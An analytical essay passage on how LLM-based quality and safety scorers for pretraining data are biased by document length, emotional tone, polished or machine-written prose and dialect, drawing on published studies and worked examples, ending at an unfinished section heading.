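A slight preference for longer texts can decide every close comparison. Suppose padding raises a judge's impression of a text by 0.2 points. Given two otherwise equal texts, the judge could choose the padded one every time. If the judge instead rated each text alone in whole points, about one in five padded texts would move up a point and the rest would keep their scores. If a tenth of a corpus were spread evenly across the point just below the threshold, padding all of it would move 2% of the corpus over the threshold.

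Win rates from comparisons therefore can't be converted into points on a value scale. Length may even raise scores under one method and lower them under the other. According to Saito and colleagues, an earlier study of news summaries found that GPT-4 preferred short summaries when rating their faithfulness and coverage, but the preference was strong only when it graded them one at a time. Zheng and colleagues also warn that single grades may miss subtle differences between answers and probably change more than comparisons do when a developer switches judges.

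A length bias can also have a larger effect in a pretraining filter than in a ranking of systems. *AudioJudge* (2025) found that models judging spoken answers preferred the longer of two answers that people had rated equal, but that this barely affected their rankings of the competing systems. Pairs rated equal made up only about a fifth of the data, and the bias didn't consistently favor any system. A pretraining filter keeps or drops each document individually rather than averaging over them. If long documents come mostly from certain kinds of website, even a small bias will change the mixture of text that the new model learns from.

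There is little direct evidence on web documents. The quality classifier in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* seems to favour shorter texts, so document scorers don't necessarily share the familiar bias towards longer chatbot answers.

### More passages, more chances

A scorer with no preference for length can still give longer documents higher scores, because they have more places in which to meet a criterion. If each passage meets it with probability p, independently of the others, the probability that at least one of n passages does so is

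1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each passage has a 5% chance of meeting the criterion, a document of 4 passages meets it 19% of the time and one of 40 passages 87% of the time.

Longer documents often should get higher harm scores. A forum thread of 40 posts is more likely to contain a slur than a thread of 4, and the safety rubric assigns a score of 4 to a slur wherever it appears. But when a document takes the score of its highest-scoring chunk, as in the pipeline of Maini and colleagues, a classifier is also more likely to flag a longer document by mistake. If it wrongly flagged 1% of harmless chunks, it would flag 4% of harmless documents with 4 chunks and 33% of those with 40.

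Small errors have a similar effect. Suppose every chunk should score 1, and the classifier's errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of half a point. The highest chunk score would then average about 1.5 in a document of 4 chunks and 2.1 in one of 40.

These figures somewhat exaggerate the effect because passages from the same document resemble each other. In the extreme case, where every passage of a document is abusive or none is, length makes no difference.

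Averaging the chunk scores instead of taking the maximum would stop scores from rising with length, but short documents would then dominate both ends of the scale, because the highs and lows of a long document cancel out. Suppose the quality scores of chunks vary independently around 2 with a standard deviation of 1, and the threshold is 3. About 2% of documents with 4 chunks would pass, and almost none with 40.

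The rubric also affects how quickly scores rise with length. The FineWeb-Edu educational rubric adds points as a document meets more criteria. Under the safety rubric, the scorer must instead "assign the highest applicable score (do not sum points)". The table compares the two rules using an invented rubric with five criteria. Each passage has an independent 5% chance of meeting each criterion. The criteria are worth one point each under the additive rule and correspond to levels 1 to 5 under the other.

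| Rule | 4 passages | 40 passages |
|---|---|---|
| Add points: average score | 0.9 | 4.4 |
| Add points: chance of a 5 | 0.02% | 50% |
| Highest level: average score | 2.2 | 4.9 |
| Highest level: chance of a 5 | 19% | 87% |

Both rules favour long documents here. The additive rule increases the average score more, since points can come from different passages of a long document. Under the highest-level rule, a single passage is enough for a 5, so even short documents get one fairly often. Really severe content is much rarer than 5% per passage, so a 5 would be less common than in the table.

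Longer documents are less likely to meet criteria that apply to the whole document. A document should get a safety score of 0 only if it contains no unsafe content. If each passage has an independent 5% chance of containing some, 81% of documents with 4 passages should score 0, but only 13% of those with 40. A developer who keeps only documents that score 0, as Maini and colleagues did when they tested deletion alone, could end up with a corpus of shorter documents even if every score is correct.

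A language model that reads the whole document at once may not behave like any of these formulas. It could miss one vicious sentence in a long, pleasant article, in which case the article's length would lower its harm score.

### When the classifier reads only the opening

Many small embedding models accept at most 512 tokens, or roughly 380 English words. If a developer cuts off the rest of a longer document, the score depends only on the opening. A 2,000-word story that starts by praising honesty but has a mechanic swindle someone halfway through would get the same score as a version with the same first 512 tokens in which the mechanic stays honest.

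Truncation limits the effect of having more passages, but it causes many misses. Suppose a passage is 128 tokens long, so that the classifier reads four of them. With the same 5% chance per passage, 87% of documents with 40 passages contain something that meets the criterion, but only 19% contain it in the part the classifier reads. The classifier would miss nearly four fifths of the documents it was supposed to find, even if it never made a mistake about the text it read.

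Training can make the effects of truncation worse. If the large model scored whole documents but the classifier sees only the opening, the classifier has to predict what comes later using only clues such as the topic, the type of website and the tone of the first few paragraphs. This would teach it to rely on surface features, whether or not the large model did. Scoring every chunk, as Maini and colleagues do, covers the whole document but brings back the problem of accumulating errors.

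Developers can test for both problems with simple edits, without using a model to rewrite the documents. They can join two unrelated harmless documents and check that the combined harm score is no higher than the higher of the two original scores. They can also move an abusive paragraph from the beginning of a document to the end, which should normally leave the score unchanged.

It also helps to compare the lengths of kept and removed texts separately for each source, because a single average over all the data can hide differences between sources. *Follow the Gradient* includes such a comparison for a filter that uses no rubric and removes the training examples most likely to push a model towards unsafe answers. In six of eleven datasets, the removed examples were 20 to 40% shorter than the kept ones, but in a collection of chatbot conversations they were 11% longer.

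## Does a positive tone raise the score?

Model judges rarely reward a cheerful tone, but they often give lower scores to answers that sound angry, sad or frightened. If document value scorers do the same, they will undervalue pages whose authors have good reason to be upset. Nobody appears to have tested this on value scorers. The tests on answers also don't show whether judges lower the score because of the emotion itself or because of the loss of clarity that tends to come with it.

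### Wording, stance and subject

A document can be "positive" in its wording, its author's moral stance or its subject. Wording is positive when pleasant expressions outnumber unpleasant ones. Stance is what the author approves of or condemns. A subject can be pleasant in itself, like a wedding, or unpleasant, like a massacre.

The invented passages below separate the three. In the last column, a text scores 5 if it supports decent treatment and 0 if it promotes harm or presents it as enjoyable.

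| Passage | Score by wording | Score by subject | Score by stance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angry account: "They left the dogs chained for three days without water. It was vile, and I am furious that nobody stopped them." | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Cheerful advertisement: "Feel wonderful again! Our sunny little sugar pills replace your insulin. We never tested them, but your family will love the new you!" | 5 | 5 | 0 |
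| Gloating account: "We left the dogs chained for three days without water. What a glorious weekend, and how we laughed!" | 5 | 0 | 0 |

Scorers that follow wording and scorers that follow subject both rate the advertisement as better than the angry account. On a safety scale, where higher means worse, both would flag the angry account and miss the advertisement for fraudulent pills. The gloating account distinguishes the two shortcuts, because only a scorer that follows wording gives it a good score. A count of positive and negative words, like the sentiment term in a regression on moral vocabulary, measures only wording.

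### The same answer in four moods

The best-known test of tone is in *Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which examined twelve suspected biases in six model judges. For each mathematics or science question in this test, GPT-4-Turbo wrote a better and a worse answer, then rewrote one to sound cheerful, sad, angry or fearful. In one example, the calculation begins with "Regrettably" and is followed by a complaint about how cruel reality is.

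The judge compared the two answers before and after the change. The robustness rate is the share of verdicts that stayed the same:

RR = (number of pairs with the same verdict before and after) / (number of pairs)

The team also sent the original pairs to each judge twice. The consistency rate (CR) is the share of pairs that got the same verdict both times. It was at least 97% for every judge on these questions, so chance explains little of the results below. The table gives the robustness rate when the better answer was made emotional.

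| Judge | Cheerful | Sad | Angry | Fearful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo) | 80% | 66% | 64% | 64% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 68% | 27% | 37% | 25% |
| GPT-4o | 73% | 34% | 24% | 36% |
| GLM-4 | 77% | 31% | 38% | 27% |
| Claude 3.5 | 61% | 26% | 26% | 26% |
| Qwen2-72B | 73% | 31% | 28% | 24% |

A cheerful tone hurt the better answer least, but that answer still lost many comparisons it had won before. When the worse answer was made emotional instead, 87 to 99% of verdicts stayed the same, as one would expect if the judges penalize emotion, since they had already ranked that answer lower. GPT-4o's published overall figure of 0.699 averages the two cases, which obscures the difference between 0.42 when the better answer was made emotional and 0.98 when the worse one was.

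ChatGPT appears least affected by tone, but this may be a result of the test's design. The better answer always came first, so a judge that tends to choose the first answer would seem unaffected by tone. In another of the team's tests, which only swapped the order of the answers, ChatGPT changed its verdict in 43% of pairs.

Ye and colleagues suggest that the judges may have inherited the human tendency to let feelings guide decisions, but that doesn't explain very well why cheerfulness also lowers the score. A simpler explanation is that emotion is out of place in an answer about dot products. It fits better in a survivor's memoir, so the size of the penalty may not carry over to web documents.

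### Newer judges

Some researchers expect judges to err in the other direction. *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems* (2025), for example, describes tone bias as a risk that a judge will confuse polite or emotional wording with quality. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges*, tested for this with 397 pairs of answers that people had already compared. A model removed emotion from the better answer and added it to the worse one. The team then measured how often a judge that had been right before the change was wrong after it:

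sensitivity = (right before and wrong after) / (right before)

| Type of judge | Sensitivity to sentiment |
|---|---|
| Kimi-K2, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1, o4-mini | 3.0–8.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B | 10.6%, 12.3% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 22.3% |
| Four models fine-tuned as judges | 20.6–51.4% |
| Seven reward models | 4.7–14.9% |

The 12.3% for Qwen2.5-7B is probably the most relevant figure here, because Maini and colleagues prompted that model as a safety scorer. The measure includes verdicts that changed by chance, which could account for most of the lowest figures. On the other hand, the team discarded any pair in which Gemini 2.5 Pro no longer preferred the better answer. This was meant to remove faulty rewrites, but it would also have removed pairs in which the emotion had swayed Gemini, and those pairs might have swayed other strong judges too.

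A judge can have a low sensitivity and still be biased about tone. A judge that penalizes emotional writing would do very well on this test, because the emotion is always in the worse answer. *BIASSCOPE*, a system by Lai, Ou and colleagues (2026) that searches for unknown biases automatically, has the same limitation. It adds a feature to the worse answer and keeps the feature as a bias only if the judge's error rate rises. If a judge penalizes anger, adding anger to the worse answer would lower the error rate, so the system would discard it.

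Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, repeated the 2024 test on current models, with the emotion on either answer and the better answer first in only half the pairs. They tested seven language models as judges, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. They also tested eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing text. Their measure of bias subtracts chance:

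excess = CR − RR

Tone was the strongest bias in the typed decision models and affected all eight. When the better answer became emotional, a typical model's accuracy fell from 99% to 42%, which is worse than guessing. The order of the answers hardly affected the 2026 language models any more, but tone affected them at least as strongly as it had affected the 2024 judges. The prompt told every judge to ignore order, length and the assistants' names, but it didn't mention tone.

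The typed decision models also suggest how tone might affect a score. Most cues in the study, such as a claim that most people prefer one answer, mainly changed low-confidence verdicts, but tone also reversed confident ones. On 19 to 24% of prompts in the tests with the strongest effects, including tone, the typical model's probability moved by more than 0.10 but its verdict stayed the same. A shift like that doesn't change the result of a pairwise comparison, but it could change whether a document passes a pretraining filter's threshold. After correcting for the side effects of rewriting, Reber and colleagues found that sentiment also mattered more in reward models than simple comparisons suggested.

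It is uncertain how much of the penalty is due to tone. In these pairs, the better answer is better mainly because it is clearer and more coherent, and an emotional rewrite can damage both qualities. If a lament about cruelty interrupts the arithmetic, a judge may be right to prefer the plainer answer. Lukassen and colleagues found that the prompt accounted for 90% of the variation in which verdicts the language models reversed. Some rewrites reversed almost every judge's verdict and others almost none, so at least some of them probably damaged the answer itself. The team notes that only human ratings of the same rewrites could settle this. They tested only comparisons between two answers, not scores for single texts.

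### Grim documents with a good purpose

Testimony, medical advice, history and crime reports often cover unpleasant subjects for a good purpose. A safety scorer that reacts to the subject will flag them even if their wording is calm. Maini and colleagues print one such error. Llama 3.1-3B, a very small model, gave a harm score of 3 to an article about drier summers in a Canadian valley, citing "Financial Advice and Harmful Activity". The article is mildly worded and recommends nothing harmful, but it predicts bad weather. The team found that the Llama models often gave a 4 or 5 to pages that human reviewers scored 0.

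*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models (2026)*, an audit of four pretraining filters and three guards that screen chatbot conversations, reports filter errors in both directions. A filter from the Dolma corpus flagged a sentence of practical health information that an annotator wanted to keep for people with the condition. None of the four filters flagged an advertisement for cannabis sweets, which two of the three guards called unsafe. A preference for upbeat text would produce this pattern, but so would a list of forbidden words that matched the health sentence and not the advertisement.

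A false-positive rate for grim, well-meant web documents would be more informative than examples, but none appears to have been published. *Towards Safer Pretraining (2025)* provides figures for estimating how much such a rate would matter. It separates toxic pages from "topical" ones, which discuss a harmful subject without a harmful purpose, as news and educational pages do. In C4, a widely used web corpus, it labels 3.4% of the text topical and 2.1% toxic. A scorer that flagged everything on a harmful subject would therefore be wrong for 62% of the text it flagged (3.4 out of 5.5).

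Suppose a better scorer catches 90% of toxic pages, wrongly flags 30% of topical ones and makes no other mistakes. It flags 1.9% of the corpus correctly and 1.0% incorrectly, so about a third of the pages it flags are harmless. Its overall false-positive rate is still only 1%, because nearly all harmless pages are about other topics. A developer should therefore report the false-positive rate for topical pages separately.

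### Rubrics that ask for pleasant text

Sometimes the scorer is only following the rubric. In the safety rubric of Maini and colleagues, a document earns a 0 only if it contains "No adult themes, violence, or references to illegal activities". Even "casual mentions of stressful topics" earn at least a 1, and a 3 covers material that "may offend or disturb". The scorer is instructed to understand the context and tone, but no level makes an exception for a text that condemns or documents what it describes.

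A woman's account of how her husband beat her would correctly score at least a 3 under this rubric, and probably a 4 if she gave details. That score would be a false positive if the developer wants to remove harmful documents.

The same paper does make this distinction in the prompt it used to check whether a finished model's answers were harmful. The team adapted that prompt from HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests. The prompt excludes text that merely serves to "respond, analyze, discuss, or otherwise react to the behavior". A similar line in the document rubric would have given the scorer a basis for treating a report of violence differently from a threat.

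The instructions for rewriting flagged documents also favour a positive tone. One of the team's prompts specifies a script that will "Conclude with a positive and constructive message", and another specifies an uplifting ending. One published example rewrites a web page about a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota. The original caption plainly states what happened and adds that such postcards were popular souvenirs. In the rewrite, a parent tells a child that it is "a very difficult and sad picture". The team prints only the opening of this dialogue, which leaves out the year, the city and the number of victims, and adds trees that the caption doesn't mention. Disapproval is explicit only in the rewrite, but the original is the better historical record.

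### When tone is part of what is rated

Tone can also be a legitimate part of a document's values. Contempt for a disabled child is a fault even in a factually correct article, and thanking a nurse shows decency that a list of her duties doesn't. A scorer that ignored tone would miss both, and couldn't tell a sincere recommendation from a sarcastic one.

A scorer that reads tone as evidence of the author's values should respond to whom the emotion is directed at. One that simply dislikes anger should mark it down regardless of its target. To find out which is happening, a developer can write four versions of the story about the dogs, with the same facts in each. In two of them the author criticizes the owner who chained them up, once calmly and once furiously. In the other two the author criticizes the neighbour who rescued them, again once calmly and once furiously. Then

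a = s(furious at owner) − s(calm about owner)

b = s(furious at rescuer) − s(calm about rescuer)

general effect of anger = (a + b) / 2

effect of its target = (a − b) / 2

If a and b are both −1, the general effect is −1 and the effect of the target is 0, so the scorer penalizes anger whatever its target. If a is 0.5 and b is −1.5, the general effect is −0.5 and the effect of the target is 1, so the scorer mostly distinguishes anger at cruelty from anger at kindness. The same design works for gratitude, where the writer thanks a nurse in one pair and an accomplice in a fraud in the other.

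The rubric may penalize furious language regardless of its target, so the developer should compare the scorer's a and b with those of human raters. The raters should also judge how clear each version is. If the furious versions are harder to follow, the developer should rewrite them before drawing conclusions about tone.

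## Does polished, formal prose raise the score?

Educational-quality filters give higher scores to polished, formal prose. Three of them scored the same web pages higher after a language model rewrote the pages in the style of Wikipedia. The effect on document value scores is still untested. It could be weaker, since clear writing is part of good teaching but has little to do with whether people treat each other decently.

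### Web pages rewritten as encyclopaedia entries

In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Mateusz Klimaszewski and Piotr Andruszkiewicz had Qwen 2.5 72B, a large open model, rewrite 100,000 random documents from FineWeb. They instructed the model to change only style and formatting, keep every fact, name and date, add nothing, and stay within 10% of the original length. They then scored both versions with the FineWeb-Edu classifier and two similar classifiers from Nvidia. The Nvidia classifiers' names suggest that they were trained on ratings from Mixtral and Nemotron-4 rather than Llama.

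| Classifier | Mean score, original | Mean score, rewritten | Pages that newly passed a threshold of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.19 | 1.49 | 6% |
| NemoCurator Mixtral | 1.17 | 1.60 | over 7% |
| NemoCurator Nemotron | 1.18 | 1.59 | 5% |

The last column comes from the body of the paper. The abstract gives about 7% for FineWeb-Edu, but the body gives that figure for the Mixtral version. The body counts only pages that originally scored 2 or less, so the abstract's figure may also include pages that started between 2 and 3, but the paper doesn't explain the difference.

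Six per cent is a lot for FineWeb-Edu, which normally keeps only about 8% of the corpus at a threshold of 3. Rewriting every page would expand the selection by roughly three quarters, unless it also pushed many pages below the threshold. The paper doesn't report how many fell below it. At a stricter threshold of 4, about 1% of the rewritten pages still passed. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz consider FineWeb-Edu the worst of the three filters at keeping such pages out of the top scores, although its average score rose the least.

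They also sampled 20,000 pages from each of 26 subject areas and scored them with FineWeb-Edu alone. Rewriting raised the average score in every area. In books and literature, nearly three quarters of the rewritten pages outscored the median original page.

One published example is a review that begins "Ok, this is one of the most perfect cups of teas I've had". The rewrite adds a heading and changes "I" to "the user", but keeps the steeping times and flavours. The score rose from 0.52 to 2.76, which would pass a threshold of 3 if a developer rounded scores to whole points. The score for a blog post inviting readers to reply to a haiku rose from −0.04 to 1.79, even though the poem stayed the same. The score for a lesson on binary code that was already orderly barely changed, from 4.17 to 4.15.

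The tea review is better evidence of an error than the averages are. The rubric gives credit for clear writing, which may justify some of the rise in the averages. But the rubric's third point also requires the text to introduce "key concepts relevant to school curricula", and neither version of the review does. A teacher applying the rubric would presumably give both versions a 0 or a 1.

### Style, clutter or formatting

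The study has no neutral rewrite as a control, so the rise of 0.3 to 0.4 points reflects all the model's changes, including any unrelated to Wikipedia.

Some of those changes may have improved the substance. The rubric counts advertisements and disorganized presentation against a page, and web pages often contain menus, slogans and broken sentences. Removing this clutter makes a page more useful in a classroom. The prompt told Qwen to keep even inessential facts, which limits changes to the substance, but the paper reports no check of whether Qwen followed that instruction. In the binary code example, Qwen added a closing sentence that recommends the lesson to educators.

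The classifiers could also be responding to the rewrites' headings and other markup, which make a page look like an article, rather than to the prose. All three classifiers use the same embedding model, so their results are not fully independent. That model processes at most 512 tokens, so if a rewrite replaces a rambling introduction with a summary, more of the useful content falls within the limit.

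The double rewrite would cancel some of the polish along with the clutter removal, so comparing registers would be more useful here. A developer could have the same model rewrite each page as a Wikipedia entry, and as a forum post and a newspaper column that are both well edited, all without headings. The classifier would be responding to tidy text in general if all three versions' scores rose by the same amount, and to the encyclopaedic register if the Wikipedia version's score rose most.

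### What the human ratings add

Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz also asked whether the fault lies in the small classifier or in the ratings it was trained on. Three master's students rated each of 100 documents with the FineWeb-Edu rubric, and Llama 3.1 70B rated the same documents. The students' scores were on average 0.77 points lower than Llama's. The researchers conclude that many of the classifier's shortcomings come from the language model that labelled its training data.

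That is plausible, but the documents weren't a random sample. The researchers chose pages whose classifier score had changed most after rewriting, then sampled them evenly across Llama's scores. Both steps could exaggerate the gap. Automatic scoring is least stable on pages with large changes, and sampling evenly makes high scores far more common than they are on the web.

An invented example shows how much the second step can matter. Suppose 10% of pages deserve a 4 and the rest deserve a 1. Llama also gives 10% of pages a 4 and the rest a 1, but three in ten of its 4s should be 1s, and it gives a 1 to an equal number of pages that deserve a 4. Its average over the whole corpus is therefore correct. In a sample with equal numbers of its 4s and 1s, though, its average is 2.5 when the correct average is 2.1. Llama's scores would seem 0.4 points too high only because the sample contains so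 many of its rare 4s.

Scoring too generously is also different from preferring a style. An annotator that added 0.77 points to every page would be too generous but would not prefer Wikipedia's prose to a blogger's. To test whether the preference starts with Llama, someone would have to have it score the original and the rewrite of each page and check whether its scores rise as the classifier's did. People would also need to rate both versions, because only their ratings can show how much of the rise the rubric warrants.

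### Older filters and social background

Concern about what quality filters select predates the rubric-based pipeline. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt the filter OpenAI used for GPT-3, its 2020 language model. The filter is a classifier that uses short word sequences to distinguish Wikipedia, books and popular web articles from random web pages. Its score is the probability that a document belongs to the first group, and it uses no rubric.

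The team applied it to 910,000 articles from student newspapers at 1,410 American high schools. Articles from larger schools in wealthier, more urban and better-educated areas got higher scores. Each effect was modest when the others were held constant. Doubling local home values was associated with a rise of one percentage point in the score, as was a 17-point increase in the share of adults with a degree. All the school and neighbourhood variables together explained 14% of the variation between schools, so they predict an individual school's score poorly. These characteristics could still change the make-up of a corpus, because they tend to occur together.

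Subject matter had much larger effects. In opinion pieces, articles about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than articles about food, and articles about sport scored 25 points higher than those about food. Using "I", "we" or "you" lowered the score by 5 points after controlling for topic and length. The rewrite of the tea review removed the first person, so the newer classifiers may also score first-person writing lower, but no one has tested this effect separately in them.

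Gururangan and colleagues then compared the filter's scores with other measures of quality. The filter gave factually reliable and unreliable news sites much the same scores. Across 12,100 English-proficiency essays, its scores had a correlation of only 0.12 with the examiners' marks and depended far more on the essay question. Essays about whether advertisements exaggerate scored highest, while those about travelling in a group, a question that tends to draw out personal experience, scored low. Pulitzer Prize-winning poetry and plays scored lower than fan fiction.

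This filter learned from a reference collection, so its faults don't transfer directly to a classifier that learned from a rubric. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* explains why such filters favour whatever is distinctive about the reference collection. An ideal classifier of this kind gives document x the score

s(x) = p_ref(x) / (p_ref(x) + p_web(x))

where p_ref and p_web are the probabilities of the document under the reference collection and the ordinary web. A feature that is common in both hardly changes the score, even if it is what the developer cares about.

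Suppose encyclopaedic phrasing appears in 40% of reference documents and 5% of web pages, a sound explanation appears in 80% of reference documents and 50% of web pages, and the two features are independent within each collection. A page with the phrasing but no sound explanation scores 0.76, while a page with a sound explanation in ordinary words scores 0.50. Nait Saada and colleagues conclude that this kind of "quality" is close to similarity of style or subject. They infer this from the fact that training on higher-scoring text did not consistently help models predict lower-scoring text; they did not vary style directly. But the formula is a good reason not to build a value classifier by training a model to recognize text like a collection of admirable essays, because if the essays are all well edited, editing will raise the score.

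### Which kinds of page get through

Rubric-based filters also change the mixture of sites and subjects. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) found that the educational classifier strongly favours pages on education, history and politics, and selects fewer on business, entertainment and travel. According to *Predictive Data Selection* (2025), the selection contains more text from sites like Britannica, Wikisource and phys.org, and less from general sites such as newspapers and fan-fiction archives.

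*Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) measured how much of such a filter's benefit comes from this change. The team sorted a 200-billion-token corpus into 24 topics and 24 formats, such as tutorials, academic writing and comment sections. Models trained on text selected by FineWeb-Edu averaged 54.2% on nine benchmarks, compared with 51.6% for models trained on unselected text. The team then copied only the filter's mixture of topics and formats, drawing pages at random within each combination. Models trained on those pages averaged 53.8%, achieving 84% of the filter's gain.

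Most of the measured benefit therefore came from choosing certain kinds of page rather than the better pages of each kind. The classifier may still separate pages of the same topic and format in ways that these benchmarks don't measure. The result also depends on the filter. DCLM-fasttext, which was trained to recognize text resembling a reference set of mostly GPT-4 conversations, got only 35% of its gain from the mixture, and it kept more creative writing and comment sections.

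Two quality filters can select pages from very different sites. *Nemotron-CC* (2024) ran the FineWeb-Edu classifier and a DCLM-based one on the same web crawl and listed the 1,000 sites that supplied the most high-quality pages under each. Only 368 sites appeared on both lists. A developer who looked at only one selection could easily mistake the traits of its pages for quality itself.

Formal registers are not always more useful for training. In *Register Always Matters*, Myntti, Henriksson and colleagues (2025) trained small models (1.7 billion parameters) on text from one register at a time and on several mixtures. The table gives each model's average accuracy on nine benchmarks.

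| Training text | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Descriptions of things and people | 45.2% |
| Opinion (reviews, opinion blogs, sermons) | 44.7% |
| Discussion forums | 43.1% |
| News | 41.8% |
| Unselected web text | 45.7% |
| Instructions and descriptions | 46.6% |
| Instructions, descriptions and opinion | 47.5% |
| The same, with narrative and discussion forums added | 46.4% |

News is among the most carefully edited prose on the web, yet it did worse than forum discussions. Opinion did nearly as well as descriptions and improved the best mixture. The tea review that FineWeb-Edu scored at 0.52 is opinion writing, so a filter that rejects such pages for their style may discard useful text.

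Myntti and colleagues trained only one model on each set, so differences of a point or less could be chance. Adding forums also left less room for other kinds of text, which may explain the drop in the last row. The benchmarks mostly test knowledge and everyday reasoning, and none measures whether a model behaves well, which is what a developer who selects documents by their values wants to improve.

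*SmolLM2* (2025) found a similar trade-off between filters. Text from FineWeb-Edu produced better results on exam questions, while the more conversational DCLM text did better on two tests of common sense. The team used a mix of 60% FineWeb-Edu and 40% DCLM, which kept nearly all of FineWeb-Edu's exam performance and most of DCLM's advantage on the common-sense tests.

### Dialect

Formal prose is usually in standard English, so a filter that favours formal prose may work against speakers of other varieties. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) looked for African American Language, a variety of English with its own consistent grammar, in 12 training corpora. An automatic classifier labelled 0.03% of FineWeb's documents as African American Language. In FineWeb-Edu, the subset of FineWeb selected for educational value, the share was only 0.0009%, about one thirty-third as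 large.

That ratio reflects subject as well as dialect. Much of the African American Language on the web is in song lyrics and social media posts, which an educational filter would reject in any dialect. The team also ran 16 filters on two sets of web documents, which the classifier had matched to African American Language and to the English associated with white Americans. Thirteen filters were more likely to remove documents from the first set. These included toxicity filters, which are closer to a safety score than educational filters are. Two of the three exceptions were trained using Wikipedia, which is surprising if formal style explains the whole difference.

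The automatic classifier is a weak point. It was trained on tweets, and three native speakers who checked its results in another web corpus often disagreed with it. They found features of the dialect in only 23% of the texts it classified with at least 90% confidence. Many of the others were lists of search terms or names of rappers. A quality filter should remove a list of search terms, so some of the 13 filters may have been reacting to junk rather than dialect.

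A further test used real speech, lyrics and tweets by African American speakers. Eleven of the 16 filters ranked the transcribed conversations above the other two sources. Since the test had no matching texts in standard English, it doesn't show how much the dialect itself lowered the scores. To measure that in a value scorer, a developer would need pairs of texts that describe the same conduct, one in the dialect and one in standard English. Native speakers should write the dialect versions, because Deas and colleagues found that many of the supposed examples online were exaggerated imitations, some from companies' social media accounts.

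Model judges may pose a similar risk, given their penalty for informal language in students' work.

### A preference for machine-written text

Language models tend to write smooth, regular prose, and model judges often score it highly. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026), people and a model judge rated human and machine stories on 11 qualities without knowing which were which. People's ratings differed significantly only on authenticity and elaboration, both in favour of the machine stories. The model judge's ratings differed on all 11 qualities, and it gave every machine story a perfect score on six of them, including originality.

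A developer also can't use a scorer to tell good machine-written documents from bad ones if it gives them all the maximum score.

In *LLM-REVal* (2025), a model polished human-written research papers paragraph by paragraph, with instructions to preserve the content. At a polishing level of 40%, the average score from model reviewers rose from 5.69 to 5.94. The reviewers also preferred papers written entirely by models. A simple length bias can't explain that preference, because the model-written papers were shorter than the human ones. The model-written papers also used a more varied vocabulary and longer words.

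However, polish can make a document better. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) had people compare scientific passages with versions that a model had improved. People tended to prefer the improved versions, mainly because these were clearer and more exciting to read, but they still preferred a substantial share of the originals. They disagreed about which version seemed more trustworthy. In *LLM or Human?* (2026), 45% of participants preferred abstracts that a model had edited, while human-written and fully machine-written abstracts were each preferred by 27 to 28%.

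A model judge that gives an edited abstract a slightly higher score may therefore agree with human readers. The stories are stronger evidence of bias, because people saw little difference in those. None of these studies measured whether a text expresses good values, and clearer prose shouldn't change that.

### Polish and decency

The educational filters are a poor guide to how much polished prose affects a value score. A rubric for decency need not include coherent writing as a criterion, and decent conduct appears in text messages as well as textbooks.

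The effect could still be considerable if a distilled classifier has learned to associate rough prose with harm, which the training mixture used by Maini and colleagues might encourage. Such a classifier would give any well-written document a better safety score, even if the model that rated the training documents did not score polished prose higher.

A forum post could describe the honest mechanic: "brakes were fine so dana goes nah keep ur money an gave the old guy his keys lol". A formal report could describe the swindle: "Although the brakes were sound, the proprietor advised replacement and charged the customer four hundred dollars." A scorer that rated the formal report higher would be giving style more weight than conduct. The design that varies style and conduct separately would measure this preference.

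Wikipedia style would be a bad choice for the polished versions. An encyclopaedia entry reports opinions without sharing them, so a model asked to imitate one will probably remove the author's judgement. "I am furious that nobody stopped them" might become "The author expresses anger about the incident". That hardly matters for an educational score, but if the value rubric gives credit for condemning cruelty, the rewrite has changed something the scorer is supposed to rate. The polished version should correct spelling, grammar and sentence structure but keep the first person and the author's judgement.

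Typos should make no difference either. A polite corporate statement about a dangerous product is just as misleading with them as without them.

### What the selected corpus would contain

A small preference for polish can have a large effect on a strictly filtered corpus. Suppose polished and rough documents are equally numerous and equally decent, and each group's scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Suppose also that rough documents average 1.5 and polished ones 1.8, a difference equal to the rise FineWeb-Edu showed.

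| Threshold | Rough documents kept | Polished documents kept | Polished share of the selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6.7% | 11.5% | 63% |
| 4 | 0.6% | 1.4% | 69% |

The imbalance grows as the threshold rises, because high scores are rare and a small advantage matters more among them. A developer who raised the threshold to select only the most admirable documents would also get documents that are more uniform in style.

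Judging by the educational filters, such a corpus would probably contain too many reference articles, academic papers, official guidance and texts that language models have written or edited, and too few forum threads, diaries, transcripts, poems and texts in non-standard dialects. The second group matters to a developer interested in values because it includes much of the writing in which people apologize, argue, ask for help and decide what they owe each other. A model trained on the first group might learn how institutions describe good conduct but see less of how people practise it.

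Machine-written text could make this worse over time. If scorers rate it higher and developers train new models on the selected documents, those models may write in an even more machine-like style, and their output will enter later web crawls. Maini and colleagues' pipeline already adds rewritten documents to the training data. If a developer rescored such documents to check that the rewriting had made them safer, part of any improvement could come from their smoother prose.

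The preference for formal prose also gives people a way to get bad material into a training set. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz warn that people could rewrite web pages to get them past a quality filter. If a value filter has the same weakness, someone promoting fraud would only need to ask a language model to make their page more formal.

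## Can a scorer be made less dependent on surface features?

Some remedies reduce a scorer's dependence on surface features, but nearly all the evidence comes from model judges and reward models. For document scorers, Hugging Face worded its educational rubric to avoid favoring one such feature, but it doesn't report how well this worked. A developer can change the rubric, the training data or the finished scores. Changes later in that sequence take less work but are more likely to remove real information along with the bias.

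### Rubrics and prompts

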